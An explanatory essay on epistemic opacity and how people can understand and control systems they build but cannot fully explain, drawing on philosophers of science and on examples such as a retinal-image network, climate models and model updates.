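# Understanding and controlling systems we build but cannot fully explain

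## What is the gap between building a system and understanding it?

The gap between building a system and understanding it is the difference between getting it to work and being able to say why it works. Engineers meet this gap in many fields, and philosophers of science have argued about it since scientists began to rely on computations too long for anyone to check. It matters in practice because someone usually has to keep the system within safe limits, and may know much less about it than the job seems to require. Neural networks are the clearest present-day example, because they are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a computer adjusts and nobody writes by hand.

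### A network that tells men's eyes from women's

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, set out to estimate people's risk of heart disease from pictures of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The team, most of them at Google, trained networks on images from 284,335 patients to predict age, blood pressure, smoking and several other things. One item on the list was sex, and there the result was startling: a score of 0.97 on a scale called AUC, in two separate groups of patients whose photographs had played no part in the training. The scale measures ranking. Pick one man's photograph and one woman's at random, and the network will give the man's the higher "male" score about 97 times in 100, where tossing a coin would manage 50. (Later papers sometimes call this 97%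 accuracy, which is a different measure.)

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex from retinal images. So no expert could have told a programmer the rule for doing it.

Poplin and colleagues tried to find out what drove the predictions. They made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that weigh most in the result, and for each kind of prediction ophthalmologists looked at 100 images without knowing what the prediction was. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map shows only a location, not which feature there made the difference, as Delavari and colleagues say of their own maps. Poplin and colleagues also drew their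 2017 maps from smaller, less powerful networks that they trained separately for the purpose, so the maps are at best indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97.

Researchers have since found part of the answer by starting from features that a person can measure. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, take 42 measurements from each photograph, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina at nine spots. On average, women's discs are more oval, their vessels run closer to the fovea (the spot of sharpest vision), and the tissue around the disc looks greener. A formula combining all 42 measurements reaches 0.80 on the ranking scale. The shortfall may come partly from the sample, 1,653 eyes against Google's 1.8 million training photographs,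 and partly from the simplicity of the formula. Yamashita and colleagues still describe the features behind the network's success as elusive.

A network may also rely on a pattern peculiar to its dataset. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method that redraws an eye photograph with one visual attribute stronger or weaker, so that a panel of experts can see what changes the prediction. More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, made one network more likely to predict "male", the opposite of what earlier research on eyes had suggested. The panel thought that the men and women in the dataset might have differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. If so, some of the network's accuracy depends on which people were photographed, and the clue could be unreliable at another clinic.

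Similar results exist for other parts of the body. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that ordinary networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays and scans in which experts see no obvious cue.

### How training works

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input into an output. Here the input is the colour values of a photograph's pixels, and the output is a score for "male". The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers called parameters, 22 million of them in the network that Poplin and colleagues used. The parameters start with random values, so the first scores are worthless. The computer then scores a photograph with a known answer, measures how far the score is from that answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A parameter $w$ becomes $w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $E$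 is the error, $\partial E/\partial w$ is the rate at which the error grows as $w$ grows, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this with many photographs, and the engineers stop it when the results no longer improve on images held back for checking. Poplin and colleagues trained ten such networks and averaged their outputs.

The engineers chose the network's architecture, the photographs, the measure of error and when to stop training, but they wrote nothing about eyes. Even if they printed out all 22 million parameters, they would find no statement like "male, because the disc is round".

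### Four abilities

Understanding a machine can mean at least four things: being able to build one, use it, explain why it did what it just did, or predict what it would do if something changed. People often have some of these abilities without the others. For example, many people can use a tumble-dryer but couldn't build one.

Nearly everyone can use a dryer, but few users could make one, and a worker who assembles dryers from a drawing may not know why the drum has holes in it. Explaining a particular result can be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) mentions a dryer that won't run because it is unplugged, which takes no special skill to work out. But an owner who works that out may not foresee that a clogged filter keeps damp air in the drum, so the clothes take longer to dry and the heater may get hot enough for a safety switch to cut it off. A repairer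 immediately foresees these effects but still could not build the motor from scratch.

People are poor judges of which of these abilities they have. Many think they understand how the pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter gets its lift, but the psychologist Frank Keil found that they are often badly wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People can easily mistake the familiarity that comes from long use for understanding.

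Google's team could build and use the retinal network, but they could not explain any of its answers in terms of eyes. It is sometimes possible to predict how well such a network will perform. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, later built a network for the same task. It was right on 86.5% of test photographs from the UK Biobank, a large research collection of mostly healthy volunteers, but on only 78.6% of photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London. Among the hospital's photographs, it was right on 85.4% of those with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of those with a diseased one. We can now predict that this network will do worse on diseased eyes, even though we can't explain any one of its answers. But we have little basis for predicting how it would handle a change nobody has tested, such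 as photographs of children.

### De Regt: seeing roughly what will follow

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science avoided the concept of understanding. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation set the terms of the debate, thought it too psychological, because a bad explanation can satisfy people as much as a good one. The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt accepted this point but distinguished the feeling of understanding from actual understanding, which he then needed a way to test.

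*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposes a test for scientific theories: a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing an exact calculation. For example, the theory that a gas consists of moving particles lets a physicist see that heating a sealed container will make the particles move faster and strike the walls harder, which raises the pressure. Whether a theory passes depends partly on whether its users have suitable skills and training, so the result can change from one period to another.

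A false theory can pass this test. Eighteenth-century chemists reasoned fluently about phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, and got much right with it. De Regt therefore also requires that an explanation fit the evidence and not contradict itself. With machines too, an operator who misunderstands how the system works may predict its behavior well for years, as long as conditions stay ordinary.

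Applied to machines rather than theories, de Regt's test would require a boiler operator to predict, before touching anything, that closing a certain valve will raise the pressure, and whether it will do so in seconds or in hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. No one understands the retinal network in this way, so finding out how it would respond to an altered photograph requires running it.

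### Hills: working with the reason

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that being told why something is so is not enough to understand why, because a person can repeat a reason without being able to use it. Understanding requires what she calls cognitive control over the reason, which she describes as six abilities. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) lists all six.

Suppose clothes come out of the dryer damp because its filter is clogged. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can infer that a clogged filter will leave clothes damp, and she can trace damp clothes back to the filter. She can also make both kinds of inference in similar cases, such as from a half-clogged filter to slightly damp clothes, or from scorched clothes to a broken thermostat.

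Beisbart argues that most of the list is easy once a person knows the explanation, and that the hard part is working out what would happen in altered cases. His example is a British Met Office climate model, which projected that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why the model gave that figure, in the sense that they know its equations and starting conditions and have good grounds to think that the computer solved the equations properly. But they cannot work out by reasoning what the figure would be if the model represented clouds differently.

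Knowing more of a system's steps would not be enough to understand it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements. In response, Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant step of a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not grasp which earlier value made a later one come out as it did, or what would have happened had one step gone wrong. Engineers who have a printout of a system's 22 million parameters are in much the same position.

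Some philosophers doubt that such abilities add anything to ordinary knowledge. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial" because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. That dispute is about how to classify understanding, and someone responsible for a machine needs the abilities either way. De Regt's boiler operator reasons from a change to its effect. Hills adds reasoning in the other direction, which that person needs when deciding whether to accept a machine's conclusion. They must trace the conclusion back to its grounds and say what would have changed it.

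### Control, and who needs to understand what

Control is the ability to keep a system's outcomes within chosen bounds despite disturbances. Control and understanding can each exist without the other. A dryer's thermostat holds the air near a set temperature without understanding anything, while a meteorologist may understand a hurricane rather well but cannot control it. Control theorists have proved theorems about whether a good controller must in some sense contain a model of what it controls.

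There are still reasons to expect understanding and control to be connected when the controller is a person. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, holds that to understand why something happens, a person must be able to use the explanation to form rational intentions across a range of conditions, which makes readiness to act part of understanding. In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that explaining even an event that is already over is worthwhile because it helps people predict and intervene later.

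Different people share the work of controlling a system, and they need not understand the same things. Builders make the system, operators run it, and overseers are responsible for noticing and stopping what goes wrong. A builder may know the design in detail but never have seen the system fail. An operator may have a good sense of how it behaves without knowing why. An overseer often arrives last and has the authority to switch the system off, but lacks the builder's knowledge and the operator's practice. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the people affected by the system mostly want to know how changing the information they supply would change the result.

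Builders may not even know much about how their system was constructed. Korot and colleagues, who are clinicians, made their network without writing code, using a Google service that chose the network's architecture for them. They say this made the design opaque. Their system worked, but they knew less about its construction than Google's team had known about its own network four years earlier.

Hills doubts that someone who understands a system can pass on that understanding just by telling others, because on her account understanding is an ability, and abilities can't be passed on by word of mouth. Others reply that people pass on understanding this way all the time. When a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands why. That one word is enough because the listener already knows how traffic delays people. An operator's manual for a dryer can rely on similar background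 knowledge, but nobody yet has an explanation of the retinal network to pass on.

A person can make a system, run it, or predict its behavior within tested limits without being able to explain what it does. Which of these kinds of understanding do people need to control a system, and can they keep that understanding?

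## What did Paul Humphreys mean by epistemic opacity?

Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher at the University of Virginia, used the term epistemic opacity for a problem that computers brought into science. A computer may take so many steps to reach a result that no person can follow them all. He was thinking mainly of simulations, which work out how something changes over time by repeating a calculation. To simulate a planet's orbit, for example, a computer uses the planet's current position and velocity to calculate what both will be a moment later, then repeats the calculation from the new values.

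In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared computers with scientific instruments. Computers let people use mathematics they couldn't work through unaided, just as telescopes let them observe things they couldn't otherwise see. But in a passage that Beisbart quotes from the book, Humphreys calls the relationship between the beginning and end of many simulations opaque, because most steps in between are "not open to direct inspection and verification".

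### Two definitions

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) distinguished two kinds of opacity that his book had treated under one name. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

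Let $R$ be the set of relevant elements, and let $K_t(e)$ mean that X knows element $e$ at time $t$. Then the process is opaque to X at $t$ if $\neg\,\forall e \in R\; K_t(e)$. It is essentially opaque to X if, for every $t$, $\neg\,\Diamond\,\forall e \in R\; K_t(e)$, where $\Diamond$ means "it is possible, for a being like X, that". One unknown element is therefore enough to make a process opaque. A process can be essentially opaque even if X could easily know any single element, because X cannot know all of them together.

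Ordinary opacity can be temporary. A new technician may find a boiler's control program opaque on her first day and master it within a month. If the program were essentially opaque to her, it would remain so however long she studied it.

Humphreys said only that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process. He noted that one reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count.

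### Checking a run by hand

Suppose that a simulation takes $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. A computer that performs a trillion a second will finish in about 17 minutes. A person who checks one operation a second, without ever sleeping, needs $10^{15}$ seconds. A year has about $3.16 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so the check takes

$$\frac{10^{15}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{years},$$

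or about 32 million years. In a life of eighty years she would get through 0.00025% of the run.

If she shared the work among a million people checking day and night, they would finish in about 32 years, but none of them would know more than a millionth of the steps. Humphreys held that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand most simulations. He thought this somewhat resembled large research projects, in which nobody understands the whole, but that the opacity of computation had a very different source.

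During the French Revolution, long before electronic computers, teams of human calculators produced huge mathematical tables, as the philosopher Eric Schliesser recounts in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*. Each calculator could do her own part without understanding the rest, but a leading mathematician oversaw the process and could in principle check any step. Charles Babbage modeled his calculating engine on this arrangement. According to Humphreys, scientists in the 1940s were the first to automate the path from theory to application in a way that put parts of it completely out of human reach.

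Humphreys would not have accepted the objection that a person could check all $10^{15}$ operations given 32 million years. He complained that philosophers too often ask what is possible in principle, when science depends on what people can do in practice. A weather forecast, for instance, is useless if it arrives after the day it predicts. He also denied that people could check the whole run even in principle, because human beings can no more have unlimited memory and speed than they can see atoms.

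### The anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys said that philosophers had nearly always treated knowledge as something humans produce, check and use. He thought that in a growing number of sciences, computers had become better authorities than people. This raises the question of how people can understand and evaluate methods "that transcend our own abilities", which he called the anthropocentric predicament.

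Humphreys distinguished an automated scenario from a hybrid one. In the automated scenario, machines carry out all of science, and nothing they produce has to suit a human mind. In the hybrid scenario, machines do part of the work and people still have to make sense of it, so models and results must suit both machines and people. Humphreys found the automated scenario philosophically more interesting, but he expected science to stay hybrid in the near term and limited his claims to that case.

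He illustrated the difficulty with a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, but it would be hard to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Those concepts describe the water as a whole, and a list of molecular positions doesn't contain them. The example goes further than Humphreys' own definitions, because a person might have a record of every element of the process and still not see what matters.

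### Frigg and Reiss: old problems in a new setting

In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss accept that simulation is an important addition to science but argue that it raises "few if any new philosophical problems". Scientists must ask whether a simplified model represents the world well enough even when they can solve it with pencil and paper. Whether the computer has solved the equations accurately is a separate, mathematical question.

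Frigg and Reiss's main example is a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. A physicist can solve the equations of motion on paper if the hinge is locked, but needs a computer if it is free. The symbol for the hinge's angle still stands for that angle, so the model relates to the world just as before. They say that if a mathematician discovered a formula for the free hinge, this would be an advance in mathematics and wouldn't change that relation. They also say that nothing would be lost if computers someday produced all their results instantly.

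Humphreys replied that the new formula would change a great deal, because the opacity would disappear and people could follow the route from the model to its prediction. He called the instantaneous computer a philosophical fantasy. He also complained that Frigg and Reiss never mention epistemic opacity, and their pendulum argument does not address it. They show that the symbols keep their meaning, but his point is that nobody can check what happens to the symbols during the computation. Frigg and Reiss's broader claim is harder to dismiss, since many worries about simulations, such as their idealised assumptions, applied to models long before.

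Frigg and Reiss do concede one new difficulty, which matters more than the dispute over novelty to anyone who has to run a system. If people solve a model by hand without algebraic mistakes and its prediction is wrong, they know that an assumption is false. When a simulation gives a wrong prediction, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the computer's approximations or both, and scientists can often test only the combined result. Even a correct prediction may be the result of two errors that cancel out, and they may stop cancelling once conditions change.

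### Which steps count?

Beisbart thinks Humphreys' definition faces a dilemma over the size of a step. The Met Office, for example, ran a climate model to project sea level from 1990 to 2100. We can describe that run as one long computation, or divide it into roughly 40,000 simulated days, since the model links its atmosphere to its ocean once a day. We can also divide it into individual additions and multiplications.

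If the steps of the simulation are large, they are clearly relevant, but there are few enough for scientists to read their results in the output, so the simulation isn't opaque. If the steps are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant. Biologists use microscopes without knowing everything that happens inside them, and Humphreys himself said that ignoring some details can improve understanding. Letting each person's interests decide what is relevant doesn't help, because whether a process is opaque would then depend on what someone happens to care about.

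Beisbart also asks what it means to "know" a step. A person might know that it took place, what it was for, or that its result was correct.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, revise the definition in a way that answers both questions. They treat a computation as a justification, a chain of reasoning from the starting assumptions to the result. A process is then opaque to a person who doesn't have access to all the steps of this justification and can't survey them. The person may lack access because the computer overwrites its intermediate values before anyone can read them. Or the computer may save everything, leaving a record too long to check. The word "survey" comes from a debate about mathematical proofs that only a computer can complete.

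Their example of a transparent process is a program that prints "hello world". Someone who knows the machine's circuits can justify every step of it, and she may count the work of a small adding circuit as a single step if she already knows how that circuit works. With a much longer program, she would run out of time. Durán and Formanek likewise read "impossible" in Humphreys' second definition as impossible for people with limited time, space and mental capacity. Checking $10^{15}$ operations is logically possible, but no human being will do it.

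This avoids the dilemma, as Beisbart acknowledges. However we divide up the run, nobody can check all of it by hand, and each step matters because the result depends on the chain being sound. Durán and Formanek argue that people can still trust such a result if the process that produced it is reliable. Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, doubts that human limits are to blame and attributes the opacity to poor software engineering.

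Beisbart objects that the repair gives a new name to a familiar task. Engineers already know that they can't verify a large program by hand, which is why they run it on problems whose answers they know. He also objects that checking a process is different from understanding it, which was the point of his super-scientist Susan. A real example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A child can learn the rules and check any single change, but it is still very hard to see why a large pattern develops as it does.

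### Opacity as difficulty

Beisbart therefore proposes a different definition, in which a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

He separates knowing from understanding because, for a simulation, knowing is easier. An explanation of the sea-level figure in terms of the computer's electronics or arithmetic would be far too long for anyone to learn, but scientists can learn one in terms of the modelled climate. A scientist who knows that explanation still can't say what would have to be different for the model to give, for example, 0.32 metres instead of 0.44.

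She could change something and run the model again, as scientists do all the time. Beisbart agrees that this helps, but it is slow. He cites a measurement in which one type of processor took about four hours to simulate a single month with a low-resolution version of the model. At that rate, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. Scientists who have run a model many times may also develop a feel for it, but they can usually predict only the direction of a change, for example that there will be more rain.

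To compare methods fairly, Beisbart measures the difficulty for average scientists who have just built a simulation and run it for the first time. He excludes people who understand it much better after long use. This makes sense for comparing simulations with laboratory experiments, for example, but it is less helpful in a control room, where the operator's own difficulty matters and she may have watched the same system for twenty years.

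### Reducing opacity

Humphreys' definitions sort processes into opaque and transparent, but San Pedro (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. A process can be less opaque to one person than to another, and it can become less opaque to someone who studies it. Essential opacity has degrees too, but the person's nature sets a minimum.

San Pedro's example is an ordinary pendulum. If $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical, $L$ its length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, its motion follows the equation

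$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0.$$

No formula made up of elementary functions solves this, so physicists usually let a computer work out the motion in many small steps. For small swings, however, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. With that substitution the equation has a simple solution for a pendulum released from an angle $\theta_0$:

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cos\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\,t\right).$$

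A student can check every line of the derivation of a pendulum's period. She can also work out the effect of a change without running a simulation. For example, a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing.

The simplified formula is somewhat less accurate. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, its true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula gives, but at 90 degrees it is about 18% longer. San Pedro concludes that modellers may have to accept more uncertainty to reduce opacity. He also wonders whether the opacity has gone or has moved into the expert's judgement about which simplifications are safe. An operator who receives the short formula without knowing that it holds only for small swings can follow all of the mathematics and still get a badly wrong answer.

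### Opacity that does not come from the person

Each of these accounts refers to what people can't do, or can do only with difficulty. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that people's limitations can't explain all opacity, because in some simulations and machine-learning systems it doesn't arise from those limitations and doesn't respond to changes in them.

The structure of software suggests what such a case might look like. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, point to the many conditional instructions in programs, of the form "if this, do that". Each one can split the program's path in two, so a program with 100 independent conditions has $2^{100}$ possible paths, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A machine that tested a billion paths every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, and one twice as fast could handle only one more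 condition in the same time.

A defender of Humphreys could answer that a being with unlimited speed would have no trouble, so the opacity still comes from a limitation, though one that every real tester shares. That seems right but explains very little. The same tester can work through every path of a program with ten conditions, so the difference comes from the number of conditions. This distinction matters in practice. If operators find a system opaque because they lack training, their employer can train them, but if the cause is the system's structure, training won't be enough and someone may have to redesign it.

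### Opacity and control

People can control a system without knowing all its steps, so a system that is opaque in Humphreys' sense may still be controllable. However, an operator does need to foresee what an action will do. Beisbart's definition comes closest to capturing this, because the understanding it describes includes working out what would happen if something were different. But it leaves out the particular person and the particular time that Humphreys' definition included, and control depends on both. If a tank will overflow in four minutes, it is little use to the operator that the designers could explain the program's behaviour by the end of the week.

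The blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases Humphreys' opacity as the inability to survey the steps in time for the person who has to decide. For control, then, we should ask how hard it is for the person in charge to work out, in the time available, why the system is behaving as it is and what an intervention would change.

Scientists can sometimes use an opaque method if they can check its results another way. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend using machine learning to make images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results. They are more worried about the simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They consider these opaque in a broader sense, taken from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, because the modellers don't fully understand why their models succeed or fail. The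 same problem affects machine-learning methods that depend on those simulations.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, connects opacity with control, arguing that scientists have more control over a method the better it meets two conditions. "Tracking" means that the method conforms to the standards of their field, and "tracing" means that at least one of them can explain in the field's own terms how a result came about. A network that detects cancer by picking up on a non-medical mark in the image may be accurate, but its answers don't track anything a doctor would accept as a reason. Humphreys feared that machine learning would take this control away from people, partly because networks build representations that people can't translate into their own terms. Ratti finds this too pessimistic, since scientists still control other important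 parts of the work.

Knowing the individual steps becomes more important after something has gone wrong. Schliesser discusses this in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* by comparing large language models with aircraft. After a crash, investigators can read the flight recorder and reassemble the wreckage to find out what failed. When a language model contributes to an accident, they may be able to show which output did the damage, but not always what in the model or its instructions caused that output. They then have much less information to help them prevent another accident.

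## How does the opacity of a trained neural network differ from that of an ordinary program?

Humphreys first described opacity in simulations, whose equations people write. If a simulated pendulum swings too fast, a programmer who knows that $L$ stands for its length can check the value and find that someone typed 0.1 metres instead of 1. Nobody can repair Google's retinal network this way. Its parameters came from training, so when it mistakes a woman's eye for a man's, there is no parameter called "shape of the optic disc" to correct.

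The British mathematician Alan Turing expected something like this opacity before anyone had built a large learning machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested making a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind line by line. He wrote that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computation, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, though Turing said this takes a struggle.

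Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already determine how it will react to whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed, and learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. In a neural network, the fixed rule is the training procedure, which fits on one line and is known to every engineer in the field. The temporary rules are the parameters, and these are the part that people can't interpret.

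### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

People also call systems opaque for reasons unrelated to learning. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and loan decisions. A company or state may keep the workings secret, the people concerned may lack the technical skill to follow them, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they must operate to be useful.

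An ordinary program can easily be opaque in the first two ways. A bank's rule for refusing loans might be only five lines long, but an applicant still couldn't understand it if the bank didn't publish it or if she couldn't read code. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" because the bank could find out the reason for its decision.

Burrell's third source of opacity remains after the bank has published everything and hired experts. She traces it to a mismatch between the mathematics, which adjusts a huge number of quantities together, and the way people reason. A loan officer might mention a low income and two missed payments, whereas a network may combine thousands of small influences, none of which would count as a reason by itself. A commercial language model can have all three problems. Its maker may keep the parameters secret, most users couldn't interpret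 them, and the maker's own engineers can't fully explain them. Publishing the parameters would solve only the first problem.

### A climate model and a language model

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even skilled people with full access to a system may lack. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the general rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data used. She argues that people can have any one of these without the others.

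A climate model's builders know what they meant the program to do, because they wrote its sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. But these models grow over many years, and programmers often get the pieces to work together with kludges, local fixes that have no theoretical justification. After enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm its builders would describe. Its structure is also hard to survey because it contains so much code, some of it from packages that other people wrote. Creel gives an example from cosmology. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages and, by comparing them, found coding errors that the field hadn't known about.

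Even correct code can produce a bad run. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. Likewise, to understand a particular run of a climate model, scientists need a record of the machine, the settings and the input data.

The pattern is different for a language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its structure is the easiest part to understand, because the code that runs it is short compared with a climate model's and consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. An engineer can explain what each line does to those tables. Functional transparency is harder to achieve. As Creel points out, a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Engineers know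 the first because they chose it, but they can't state, for example, the rule by which the resulting algorithm tells a sarcastic remark from a sincere one.

For run transparency, an engineer needs the full text given to the model, including any instructions the company placed before the user's question. She also needs the exact version of the parameters and a record of the random draws the software usually uses to choose among likely words. With these and the same hardware, she may be able to reproduce a strange answer exactly, but she still won't know why the model gave it or whether a slightly different question would have had the same result.

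Humphreys hoped that splitting a model into steps, each acceptable both alone and together with the others, would lead to an explicit algorithm for the whole. Creel replies that any program can be split into steps, and that this often explains little. A neural network splits cleanly into simple arithmetic, but someone who followed every step would be no better off than Beisbart's super-scientist Susan.

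The same difficulty can arise without a neural network. In genetic programming, a computer mixes and mutates pieces of code, keeps the programs that perform best and repeats the process. The winning program consists of ordinary instructions, but people may find it very hard to say what algorithm it follows. So whether a person designed the procedure seems to matter more than whether the result looks like a program.

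Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Neural networks could do the sorting faster, but no one could reconstruct why a network had discarded a given collision, and some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". A filter written by people might also discard the wrong collisions, but physicists could read its rule to see what sort of event they were missing.

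### Features that match no concept

In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Rafael Alvarado and Humphreys call a system representationally opaque when its internal representations have features that correspond to no familiar concept. (A different Alvarado wrote *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*.) Humphreys later added that a network's representations are *implicit*, meaning that people would have to work out what they refer to and often have no method for doing so. They are also *distributed*, with many units helping to represent each feature and each unit helping to represent many features.

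A made-up example with two units shows what distribution does. Suppose a network has to keep track of how oval an optic disc is, $o$, and how green the tissue around it looks, $c$. A programmer would store the two values separately and label them. Training might instead produce two units with the values

$$h_1 = o + c, \qquad h_2 = o - c.$$

Neither unit stands for shape or colour alone. A person who knew how the two features were mixed could recover them, since $o = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $c = (h_1 - h_2)/2$. A real network may mix features across thousands of units in more complicated ways, and nobody has a list of those features.

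Undoing the mixture might not be enough, because the recovered quantity could be a real property of eyes that no ophthalmologist has ever noticed. Researchers are trying to develop better methods of analysis, which could help with the mixing. But if people lack the concept, they would have to learn it, and it isn't obvious that they always could. Alvarado and Humphreys ask whether some representations are permanently unknowable.

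Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Specialists who apply machine learning to brain scans typically choose the features themselves, such as cortical thickness, and can defend each choice by the standards of their field. When a network constructs its own features, the specialists lose that defence, because they can't say how the features came about or whether those features reflect anything psychiatrists consider relevant.

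### What this does to control over outputs

When nobody can interpret a network's features, scientists can't check its outputs against the standards of their field, which weakens what Ratti calls tracking. Scientists also find it hard to foresee certain failures. For example, changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier go wrong.

Ratti argues that how much this opacity matters depends on what the scientists want. Cancer biologists who want to explain a tumour need to know which genes and molecules act on which others, and a large network's parameters don't translate into a mechanism of that kind. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements, and the network's opacity doesn't impair control.

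People also decide what counts as a good output. Let precision, $P$, be the share of a network's tumour alarms that are correct, and recall, $R$, the share of actual tumours that it finds. A common score combines them:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Suppose network A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and network B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. With $\beta = 2$, which gives more weight to finding tumours, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are swapped. To choose $\beta$, someone has to decide whether missed tumours are worse than false alarms, and they can do so without understanding either network.

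This gives people real control, but mostly when they build and select a network. It is of limited use to a doctor who doubts a particular result. Ratti also warns that scientists who adopt these tools may drift towards the goals that the tools serve well. Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms, and machine learning pushes them towards prediction and classification.

### When the system changes under its users

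Developers often retrain networks because the conditions they are used in change, as when a hospital replaces its record-keeping software or begins to see a different mix of patients. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the details of a second patient who is the same in every relevant respect, and receives a different diagnosis. Hatherley calls this problem *update opacity*, meaning that even experts who inspect the system can't explain why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

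A programmer can compare the old and new versions of an ordinary program to see which lines have changed. Retraining may alter every parameter in a network a little, and a list of 22 million small differences would not explain the change. The changes are also hard to trace back to the new data. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes *inference-opacity*, which concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, from *training-opacity*, which concerns how its parameters arose from the training data. Hatherley notes that even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different network. Adding data also sometimes makes a network less accurate.

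An update can cause trouble even if it makes a system more accurate. Suppose the old version diagnosed 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and the new one gets 930 right. It may have corrected 70 old mistakes and introduced 40 new ones. A doctor who has learned from long experience when to rely on the system is likely to accept some of those 40 mistakes, because they are in cases where it used to be right. Hatherley cites research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates could sharply reduce the joint accuracy of people and system until the people adjusted their expectations. In Humphreys' terms, a process can later become more opaque to someone even if she has not changed.

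Hatherley gives two reasons for treating this as a greater problem in machines than in human experts, who also change their minds. A patient can ask a doctor why her advice has changed, and one update to a widely used system may affect millions of decisions. The point about scale seems stronger to me, since people often explain their own decisions poorly, as Müller observes.

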